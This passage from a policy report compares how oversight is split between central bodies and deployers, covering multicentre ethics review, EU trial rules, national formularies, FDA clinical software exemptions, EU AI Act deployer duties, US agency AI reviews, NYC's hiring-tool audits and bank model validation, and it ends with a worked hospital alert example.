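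Work could pile up in the same way if a national body tested AI tools for every hospital and each hospital still sent them through its old approval process. The national test would then add a step without removing one.

### A trial that only partly centralised

The leaders of ADAPTABLE, a trial comparing two doses of aspirin in 15,000 heart patients, wanted a single central review board. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* (Marquis-Gravel, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) reports that many of the participating networks could not fully hand over review. Some used one board for their own network, some added a local administrative approval, and a minority kept separate boards at every site.

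The median time to approval was 199 days, with a range of 31 to 474. Three networks that had one approval for several sites took 111, 125 and 230 days, so a shared board was not always faster. Some hospitals still refused to rely on an outside board for fear of liability, despite OHRP's earlier assurance.

Patients joined the trial through a website, a method many boards had never considered. Local boards asked for different changes, and the coordinating centre had to negotiate with each one separately. Marquis-Gravel and colleagues think, surely correctly, that answering one board would have been more efficient.

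But one of the local objections improved the trial. Some boards worried that online consent would exclude people who did not use the internet, so the trial's leaders added a second route in which research staff helped patients to enrol and a call centre followed up with them. A single board might have raised the same point or missed it. One official told Corneli and colleagues that one board out of 14 would notice a missing risk and the correction would spread to the other sites. "Less eyes can mean less opportunities to catch something," the official said. Having many reviewers makes it more likely that one will catch a problem, as the arithmetic of forty boards suggested, but the advantage depends on the objection reaching every site.

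### What single review costs

Single boards charge fees, usually one for the protocol and another for each site. Allen, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Single IRB Expenses Could Jeopardize the Success of Multicenter Trials*, studied how these costs would have affected 12 completed trials in orthopaedic trauma. They estimated that single review would raise direct costs by $26,000 to $141,000 per trial, with a mean of $86,000, or about 6% of the budget. This would leave less money for everything else and reduce the best number of sites by four on average. Having fewer sites can slow recruitment and make the group of patients less varied.

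These effects were modelled on trials that had already finished, by researchers who run such trials themselves. The figures also do not show the net cost to the country. Universities paid for local review boards out of the overheads they charge on grants, while single review moves the expense into the budget of the individual trial, where researchers notice it. The local reviews in the Parkinson's disease trial cost more than the average increase in the orthopaedic trials, although these were different kinds of study.

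The influenza study found that single review cost more than its estimates for local review, but it had no reliable baseline for local costs. Johnson and colleagues add that nobody has fully counted what institutions have spent on new software, staff and training.

A fixed cost is easier to justify when many sites share it. In the Parkinson's trial, separate local review cost $2,900 per site. If a single review cost $20,000 to set up plus $1,500 per site (both invented figures), it would cost $23,000 for two sites, compared with $5,800 for local reviews. It would become cheaper at 15 sites. This pattern fits Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that the federal requirement might start at five sites instead of two. Green and colleagues also question using single review for low-risk studies, which most local boards approve in less than two weeks.

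### Whether participants are safer

A reform can save time by removing useless work or useful checks, and approval times look the same either way. To tell which happened, someone would have to measure how well review protects people.

The HHS Inspector General recommended in 1998 that federal agencies discuss how to evaluate review boards, and a presidential bioethics commission repeated the recommendation in 2011. By the time of GAO's 2023 report, neither OHRP nor FDA had worked out how to do it. While revising the Common Rule, HHS considered a national database of harms to participants, which might have allowed comparisons between boards. It dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the results would be valid.

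It is difficult to compare review systems by how much harm they prevent, because harm is rare and has many causes. If one participant in 1,000 suffered a serious harm that better review could have prevented, and a new system halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 participants under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. About 38,000 people in total took part in the trials behind the 50 new therapies that FDA reported approving in 2021. Researchers would also have to separate the review board's influence from that of the sponsor, the hospital and the doctor who ran the trial.

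GAO therefore listed indirect methods. Experts could watch board meetings, researchers could survey participants, or boards could review mock protocols that contain known ethical problems. Mock protocols, which GAO had used in its own undercover test, are the most practical of these for comparing central and local boards.

OHRP then asked for help from its advisory committee, SACHRP, which the Trump administration later disbanded. SACHRP (2023) replied that inspections, accreditation and staff training were only proxies for effectiveness. It recommended more money for inspections now and research grants to develop better measures.

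GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented. HHS had consulted experts, as GAO asked, but adopted no new way to measure effectiveness. GAO's other three recommendations, on inspections and the data behind them, were still open in December 2025, and OHRP said that staff cuts had slowed its work on them. FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years.

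The evidence shows neither that single review has harmed anyone nor that it is as safe as the local review it replaced. HHS made single review compulsory without first collecting baseline data, so even a good measure of safety introduced now would have few purely local reviews left for comparison.

### FDA's unfinished rule

Many privately funded drug trials remain outside the federal single-review requirements. In September 2022, FDA proposed extending single review, but its proposal did not quite match the existing rules. Green and colleagues point out that it would have left out drug studies that need no application to FDA and device studies that follow FDA's abbreviated requirements. Those studies could still need a single board if NIH or another federal agency paid for them. Researchers had asked for one consistent rule, and the proposal would have added a third version.

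On 22 June 2026, FDA (2026) published measures to speed up drug development as part of a wider HHS plan. The plan promised to expand the use of SMART IRB and to test ways of starting ethics review earlier, but on single review HHS said only that FDA was "considering rulemaking", almost four years after the proposal. In December 2026, CTTI, a body that promotes better clinical trials, still called an extension of single review to FDA-regulated trials "potential" in *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026).

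HHS presents the change mainly as a way to start trials faster, since American sponsors increasingly run early drug trials in China and Australia. But its own plan lists budget and contract negotiations as key barriers to opening a trial. A single board would not shorten those negotiations, so trials may not start as quickly as HHS wants even if FDA completes the rule.

### Europe's division by law

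The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which dates from 2014 and has applied since January 2022, divides the work of reviewing medicine trials. A sponsor sends one application through a shared portal to every country where it wants to run the trial.

Part I of the application covers what is the same in every country, such as the trial's expected benefits, risks and design, and the quality of the drug. One country, called the reporting member state, leads the assessment and the others comment on it. Part II, which each country decides for itself, covers consent, recruitment, payments to participants, data protection, compensation for injury, and the suitability of researchers and sites.

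A country can reject the conclusion on Part I only if participants would get worse treatment than is normal there, if the trial would break certain national laws, or if the country doubts the safety of participants or the reliability of the data. It must also refuse the trial if its ethics committee gives a negative opinion that applies to the whole country under national law.

The first of these grounds addresses a problem that the American single boards discovered by accident. In several trials, the Trial Innovation Network's boards found that usual care differed between hospitals, so the same experimental treatment carried a different balance of risk and benefit at each. They often learned this late, from conversations with site staff. Under the European rule, each country knows in advance to look for this difference.

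The law also limits the process to 60 days if nobody asks the sponsor a question: ten to check that the application is complete, 45 to assess both parts and five to decide. Questions can extend this to 106 days. If a country does not announce its decision in time, the conclusion on Part I stands as its decision, so it can't block a trial by doing nothing.

This division can still lead to duplicated work because it splits review among countries rather than between hospitals and a regulator. Each country chooses how its ethics committees take part, and the requirements for Part II vary. The regulation would not have covered the brain injury study because that study did not test a medicine.

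Evidence on its results is thin. A 2024 report that the European drug industry commissioned from the data company IQVIA found that Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. Most of that fall came before the regulation applied, so the regulation can't have caused that part, but it had not reversed the decline by 2023. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed shorter deadlines, which suggests it was not satisfied with the speed of review.

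### National drug lists

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run a national formulary since 1997, and its clearest results are on price. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office compared 399 drugs and found that the VA had paid about 54% less per unit in 2017 than Medicare's private drug plans. The formulary is only one reason, because federal law also caps what manufacturers may charge the VA for brand-name drugs.

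Huskamp, Epstein and Blumenthal (2003) came closer to isolating the formulary's effect in *The Impact of a National Prescription Drug Formulary on Prices, Market Share, and Spending*. They studied drug classes where the VA had chosen preferred products. Doctors switched to the preferred drugs, manufacturers cut their prices sharply and spending fell.

The effect on access is harder to judge. A 2001 GAO report found that 70% of VA prescribers thought the formulary contained, to a great or very great extent, the drugs their patients needed, and that patients had complained little. In a 2005 paper for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, the economist Frank Lichtenberg criticized the formulary for including only 38% of the drugs approved in the 1990s and 19% of those approved since 2000. But doctors can request an exception for an unlisted drug, and newer drugs are not always better,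 as rofecoxib showed.

The exceptions make a national list workable, but a patient who waits two weeks for one has in practice been refused. The VA requires its staff to decide exception requests within 96 hours, and GAO reported in 2010 that the VA needed to do more to make sure they did.

Hospitals do not always follow a national list either. Two of the three VA hospitals that GAO visited for its 2001 report had left more than 140 required drugs off their own lists. The VA owns its hospitals and employs their doctors, yet it had trouble making them follow one list. A regulator that neither owns the hospitals nor employs their staff would have less control.

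England is also trying to centralise review, though part of it is already national. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses new medicines for the whole country, and the health service must normally fund those it recommends. Local committees still keep their own formularies, which determine much of what doctors prescribe first. In its ten-year health plan of July 2025, the government promised a single national formulary within two years. A national board would rank medicines by how well they work and what they cost, and doctors could still choose a lower-ranked one if they followed NICE's guidance.

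A national ranking would remove some of the inconsistency found among the Spanish hospitals, but any error in it would apply nationwide, and places with unusual antibiotic resistance would need exceptions. The deadline is mid-2027, so England has no results yet. The VA's experience suggests measuring from the start how long doctors wait for an exception and how many local committees still assess drugs that the national board has already ranked.

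## How current AI rules divide the work and how deployers have performed

Several AI rules already leave part of the checking to hospitals, employers, banks and public agencies, and auditors have examined how well some of them did it.

### Hospital software that FDA does not review

The FDA reviews hospital software only if it counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the exclusion, which has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record. It must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating illness. Finally, the professional must be able to check the reasons for a recommendation,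 so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on it, a phrase from the law quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 interpretation of these conditions with a looser one. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, FDA will now leave alone a tool that gives a single recommendation instead of several options, if that recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises developers to still expect FDA oversight if their software interprets images or signals, gives time-critical directions or hides its reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought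 it unusual that FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

Sepsis software would seem to need FDA's review because its warnings are time-critical. FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool, from the company Prenosis, in April 2024. By then, hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model without a regulator's decision on it, whether or not the law required one.

When software is exempt, the law relies on the individual doctor or nurse to check it. If a program suggests a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are weak, the doctor can look at the kidney test. This catches mistakes about one patient, but it can't reveal that a program misses two-thirds of cases, because the doctor never sees the warnings it failed to give. Only the hospital or the developer can count the missed cases, and the exemption doesn't require either to do so.

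HHS did give hospitals one duty of their own. Under a 2024 anti-discrimination rule, hospitals that take federal money had to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to identify decision-support tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This duty does not cover overall accuracy, so a hospital could meet it with a tool that misses most cases of sepsis at the same rate in every group.

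### Disclosure by developers and advice from accreditors

Companies that make federally certified patient-record software must give customers details of the predictive tools they supply with it, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. These details, which officials call a "model card", include the tool's purpose, its training data and the tests it has passed. A hospital committee could use the card to evaluate a tool. But the requirement covers only tools that come with the record software, so a hospital may get nothing similar for a tool it buys elsewhere. Certification also tests only that the software can display the card, so it doesn't verify the developer's figures.

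The model card requirement took effect in January 2025. About a year later ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, proposed to drop it entirely. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC argued that the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and that removing them fitted the White House's AI policy. The proposal had not been finalised in late August 2026.

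ONC may be right that the cards have changed little in patient care, since many hospitals have no staff with time to read them. But a hospital can't find out what data went into a model by testing it on its own patients. Without the rule, each hospital would have to negotiate for that information in its contract, and small hospitals have little power to insist on it.

Hospitals get their main advice on their own duties from private bodies. In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, formed a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the non-profit behind the plan for shared testing laboratories. The Joint Commission (2025) hoped to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. In September the partners published their first guidance, which CHAI (2025) presented as a basis for hospitals' internal governance.

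*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general, lists the seven elements of the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance. Hospitals should have a formal structure for governing AI, protect patients' privacy, secure their data, monitor the quality of tools in use, assess risk and bias, train staff, and let them report safety problems anonymously. Hospitals should also have policies on local validation, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance*.

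All of this is voluntary, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The partners plan more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate. The Joint Commission could do much more by making local validation a condition of accreditation, which would require hospitals to show inspectors their results. Its inspectors already visit hospitals, and most hospitals use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. For now, the best evidence of what hospitals do is their own survey answers. About three in five hospitals using predictive models said they tested accuracy on their own data.

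### The European Union's deployer duties

The EU AI Act gives most of the work to the developer. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the sorting of emergency patients. The high-risk category also includes some AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, document it and declare that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, no outside body confirms the developer's declaration. National authorities can investigate after the system goes on sale.

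Article 26 sets out the duties of an organisation that deploys a high-risk system. The organisation must follow the developer's instructions and assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months and tell workers before using such a system on them. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the developer and the authorities.

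None of these duties specifically requires local validation. The deployer must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how closely it checks depends largely on what the developer wrote. A hospital must compare alerts with confirmed cases every quarter if the instructions require it, but if they only require staff to watch for unusual results, a slow decline in accuracy could go unnoticed.

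Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment for public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who it could affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. A distant developer could not answer most of these questions because they concern local context. The deployer then sends the result to the national authority but doesn't have to wait for approval, so the assessment is closer to a notification than to an ethics board's review.

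No deployer has had to do any of this yet, so there is no record of how the EU's division of work performs. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The impact assessment moves with the rules for stand-alone systems, as Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act Delay Explained* predicted before the change passed. The amending regulation set an earlier date, 2 December 2026, for new bans and for a duty to label synthetic content from systems on the market before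 August 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

### Federal agencies that review their own AI

The US government has more experience of deployer review because its agencies must themselves review the AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies, set the current rules in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). This memorandum replaced a similar one from the Biden administration.

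OMB sets minimum checks and collects reports, but it does not test any AI. Each agency decides which of its AI uses are high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets benefits. But an agency official can decide, in writing, that a particular use on the list does not meet the definition.

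Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, an agency must test it in conditions like those it will face and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the AI, train its operators, and give people affected by a decision a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model may test it by querying it or by having the vendor run test cases the agency supplies. If it relies on the vendor's results, it has little defence against selective reporting.

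The agency's reviewer has much less power than an ethics board, because the official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments but may sign anyway. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Small, temporary pilots are exempt. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the checks to their other high-impact uses or stop using them.

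The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the AI risk management deadline. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any AI use that fell short of the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither replied nor published an update. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown, but agencies had had a year's notice.

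Other agencies avoided the checks by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records system, and the Department of Energy did it with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot. FedScoop found very few waivers. In one, the Department of Energy excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, though it had not classed the tool as high-impact. A low number of waivers is poor evidence of compliance, because an agency that reclassifies a use doesn't need one.

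Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examines agencies' disclosures for 2025, which listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Agencies compiled most of these lists before the April deadline, so some may have filled the gaps since. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses with the previous year's lists. Agencies had kept 175 of the riskier ones in the strict category, added eight to it, and moved 32 out, usually because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

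Agencies differ widely in how they apply the definition. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that HHS put two of its nearly 450 uses in the strict high-impact category, while the VA put 59% of its uses there. Part of the difference is that the VA runs hospitals and HHS mostly doesn't, but HHS also listed 89 health and medical uses. One HHS office receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of migrant children it has released from its care. In 2024 the office listed an AI tool that would sort these reports and recommend which to handle first, and classed the tool as safety-impacting. The 2025 list has a very similar tool that extracts facts from the reports. Its description doesn't mention priorities, and HHS decided that it was not high-impact. HHS may have narrowed the tool or only its description, and outsiders can't tell which from the two sentences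 it published.

Inspectors with access to internal records found problems that the public lists did not show. At the Department of Agriculture, 73 of 82 AI uses had gone into operation without the security authorisation that the department requires of all its systems, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors also asked for evidence that officials had assessed eight uses that looked potentially high-impact, but officials had not performed or documented the assessments. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy on time, but missed the deadline for the safety checks. It blamed nobody else and accepted all four recommendations.

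The VA had done its paperwork well but left out tools it offered across its workforce. Its staff used two general chat tools to draft clinical notes and summarise patients' care. The inspectors found 135 shared prompts on one internal site, 79 of them clinical. The VA had classed a specialised note-writing tool as high-impact, which brought testing and human oversight, but it had not classed the chat tools that way, even though staff used them for similar work. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The VA also could not tell which notes AI had helped to write, so it could not have traced a pattern if patients came to harm. It agreed, at least in principle, with all three of the inspectors' recommendations.

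The Internal Revenue Service's list also had gaps. GAO found that it omitted several AI tools that IRS officials said contractors were providing to help build criminal cases. In July 2026, the HHS inspector general (HHS OIG) announced a review, *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that may show whether HHS's count of two high-impact uses is accurate.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, narrowed the high-impact category by telling agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants generally falls outside it if an official independently reviews the evidence before deciding. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thought agencies had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but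 objected that AI recommendations could strongly influence hiring without going through the minimum checks.

Whether OPM's reasoning holds depends on how officials use the tool. Suppose AI ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 100 files. The official can judge those 100 independently, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 900. To check whether it rejected good candidates, the agency would have to read a random sample of the 900 files, which is the kind of test the high-impact category would require.

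### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or sorts people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises these duties, and employers that breach them can be fined. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law but does not examine the tools itself.

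The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's rate is 0.75 times the men's. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a low ratio. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks good workers, so an employer could publish a perfect ratio for a tool that chose people at random.

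In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The audit rate was under 5%, but the other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered and don't have to publish the decision.

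Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them. Published audits can't show which explanation is right, because that would require results from the employers that published nothing.

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors also criticised the city's handling of complaints. Complaints are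 a weak basis for enforcement here because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. City inspectors also had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The city has a similar problem with its own AI. A state audit in August 2026 found that it relied on its agencies to report which tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. A longer list may mean that reporting has improved or only that agencies are using more AI, and the city can't tell which without checking some agencies' systems itself.

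### Banks and their model validators

Banks have the longest experience of reviewing statistical models, which they use to decide on loans, detect fraud and estimate possible losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), two of the federal agencies that supervise banks, issued joint guidance usually known as SR 11-7. They expected each bank to approve its own models, and their examiners inspected the bank's approval process instead of approving each model themselves.

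A bank following the guidance kept a list of its models. Before the bank relied on a model, people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval validated it. They checked the theory and data behind the model, compared its predictions with what later happened, and continued these checks while the bank used it. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge to find the faults and enough standing to get them fixed. The bank's internal auditors then checked that the validators were doing their job.

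These requirements also applied to models the bank bought. Even if a vendor refused to reveal its code, the bank had to test the product against the bank's own results and understand where it would fail. Youssef and colleagues want hospitals to do this kind of local validation, which supervisors asked of banks more than a decade earlier.

An independent review unit can still fail. In January 2012, JPMorgan's review group approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio in its investment office. The model roughly halved the reported risk. It ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The portfolio went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the review group had rushed under pressure from the investment office to approve the model, and may have overlooked flaws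 it could see. Examiners did not prevent the loss either.

It's hard to say how typical this was, because bank examiners' findings are confidential and the public mostly hears about failures that caused very large losses. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms adopted the guidance voluntarily because it was the most concrete document available. That is evidence that professionals found it useful, but not that it reduced losses.

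The agencies replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new version as risk-based, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*SR 26-2*, 2026). According to RiskTemplate, the old threshold was $1 billion. The third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including one on examining credit-scoring models.

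The new guidance still covers ordinary predictive AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the systems banks have the least experience testing. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the agencies calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving."

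The change is a useful test of why banks maintained their validation units. If the units stay the same size without the threat of criticism, professional habit and self-interest were probably the main reasons, but if they shrink, inspection mattered more. Someone would need to start collecting staff numbers soon, while banks still remember what they had in 2025.

### Why some deployers check more than others

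Nobody has measured whether any of these arrangements prevents harm, so the only basis for comparison is whether deployers seem to do the checks. Large banks under the old guidance probably did the most. Federal agencies ranged from the VA, with 90 completed entries, to the Department of Agriculture, with missing assessments. New York's employers left the least public evidence of their checks. The arrangements differ in who reviews the tool, who inspects the reviewer and who is harmed by a bad choice.

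| Deployer | Reviewer inside the organisation | Outside inspection | Who bears most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital choosing drugs | Pharmacists and a committee | Accreditors and Medicare | Patients |
| Hospital using AI that FDA has not reviewed | A committee, if the hospital sets one up | None specific to AI | Patients |
| Federal agency | A colleague who did not develop the AI | Inspectors general and GAO | People the agency decides about |
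| New York employer | None required | The city, usually after a complaint | Rejected applicants |
| Bank before April 2026 | A separate validation unit | Bank examiners | The bank for bad loans, applicants for wrong refusals |

Internal review is more likely to work when the reviewer doesn't report to someone who wants the tool. M-25-21 makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and also lets that officer grant waivers and overrule decisions about which uses are high-impact. Banks kept the people who want a model separate from the people who check it, but JPMorgan's loss shows that this can still fail if the first group can rush the second.

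Outside audits also revealed more than self-reporting. Auditors found the Department of Agriculture's missing authorisations, the VA's untested chat tools and the tax authority's unlisted software because they could demand documents and interview staff. Each organisation's own report had given a better impression. But these audits are occasional, and an inspector general can only recommend changes, not order them.

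Professional duty works where one person sees the whole decision. A pharmacist who recommends a drug can read the trials and could lose their licence over a bad recommendation. A doctor who uses a chat tool to draft a note could also lose their licence and can correct the note in front of them, but can't see that the tool makes the same mistake in one in every 50 notes across the hospital. The VA relied on its doctors' judgement for a problem that only the organisation could see. Most recruiters have no professional body that could discipline them for using a bad screening tool.

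Deployers also look harder for errors that cost them money. Suppose a bank earns $500 on a loan that the customer repays and loses $6,000 on one that defaults. Lending to the wrong person costs it 12 times as much as refusing the right one. The bank also sees every default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. So a careful bank will be good at finding bad loans but poor at finding mistaken refusals, which is why federal law separately requires lenders to give refused applicants the reasons. An employer has even less incentive to look for mistaken rejections, because if software rejects a good candidate, the employer can usually hire another and will never notice.

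Hospitals fall somewhere in between. A missed case of sepsis harms a patient whom the staff know, and the family may sue. But staff notice false alarms more readily, because these take up nurses' time every day, while a missed case can look like the ordinary course of the disease. Lessons from formulary committees therefore apply fairly well to AI in hospitals if somebody counts the missed cases. They apply poorly to hiring, where the people harmed are strangers who don't know software was involved.

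Another weakness of the rules is that whether they apply often depends on how much a person relies on the AI's output, which is harder to judge than whether a product is a drug. The organisation that would have to do extra work if the rule applied usually makes this judgement. FDA asks whether the clinician is meant to rely primarily on the software, OMB asks whether the output is a principal basis for the decision, and New York City asks whether it outweighs every other factor. People who can see a computer's recommendation tend to follow it, so an official may sincerely believe they are deciding independently even though they seldom disagree with it.

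Agencies could measure how much officials rely on AI, instead of asserting it, by giving them some cases without the AI's recommendation and comparing their decisions with those on similar cases where the recommendation was visible. Alternatively, OMB could ask only whether AI is part of a decision at all. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that this is much easier to tell. That test would cover many minor uses as well as the 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then exempted. Agencies have not finished the checks on 445 uses, so they would need a much shorter set of checks for the minor ones.

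## A division of oversight worked through for one AI tool

Suppose a company sells 300 American hospitals software that scores each ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within the next 24 hours, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Two of the buyers are a teaching hospital with 40,000 ward admissions a year and a 25-bed rural hospital with 800. The product, hospitals and figures are illustrative, but they resemble real ones. According to *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, 3% to 5% of patients outside intensive care deteriorate this badly. At 5%, the teaching hospital would have 2,000 such patients a year, and at 3%, the rural one would have 24.

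Hundreds of hospitals have adopted a similar product, Epic's Deterioration Index, since its release in 2017. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study at eight Midwestern hospitals, found that the best score for triggering a response was still unclear and that Epic did not report accuracy by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Each hospital had to choose a score and check accuracy across these groups itself, or leave those questions unresolved.

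### Seven questions and four tests

Reviewers of the alert have to answer seven questions. Does it work? Is the evidence for that sound? Is it fair across groups of patients? Does it work at this hospital? What score should trigger an alert? Who responds? When should someone switch it off?

Four tests help to decide whether the hospital or the central authority (the centre, for short) should answer each one.

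1. Does the answer differ by site? If not, one body should answer once for everybody.
2. Does an error harm people beyond the site? If so, the site should not have the last word.
3. Does the reviewer gain from a yes? If so, somebody else should decide, or at least check.
4. Can the reviewer measure the answer? If not, somebody else should do the measuring.

The tests sometimes conflict, most often when the answer differs by site but the site can't measure it. In that case the centre can measure it while the site still decides.

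| Question | Does the answer differ by site? | Does an error spread? | Who gains from a yes? | Who can measure it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Not if the version is the same | To all 300 hospitals | The developer | The centre, from many hospitals' records | Centre |
| Is the evidence sound? | No | To all 300 | The developer | Specialists at the centre | Centre |
| Is it fair across groups? | A little | To all 300 | The developer, and hospitals that have already paid | Only a body with pooled records | Centre, after hearing from sites |
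| Does it work here? | Yes | Rarely | The department that asked for it | The teaching hospital alone, the rural one with help | Site |
| What threshold? | Yes | No | Managers short of staff gain from a high one | Both | Site, within the centre's limits |
| Who responds? | Yes | No | Managers gain from a cheap plan | Site | Site |
| When does it go off? | Sometimes | If the fault is general | The developer and the department gain from keeping it on | The centre for rare faults, the site for obvious ones | Either, alone |

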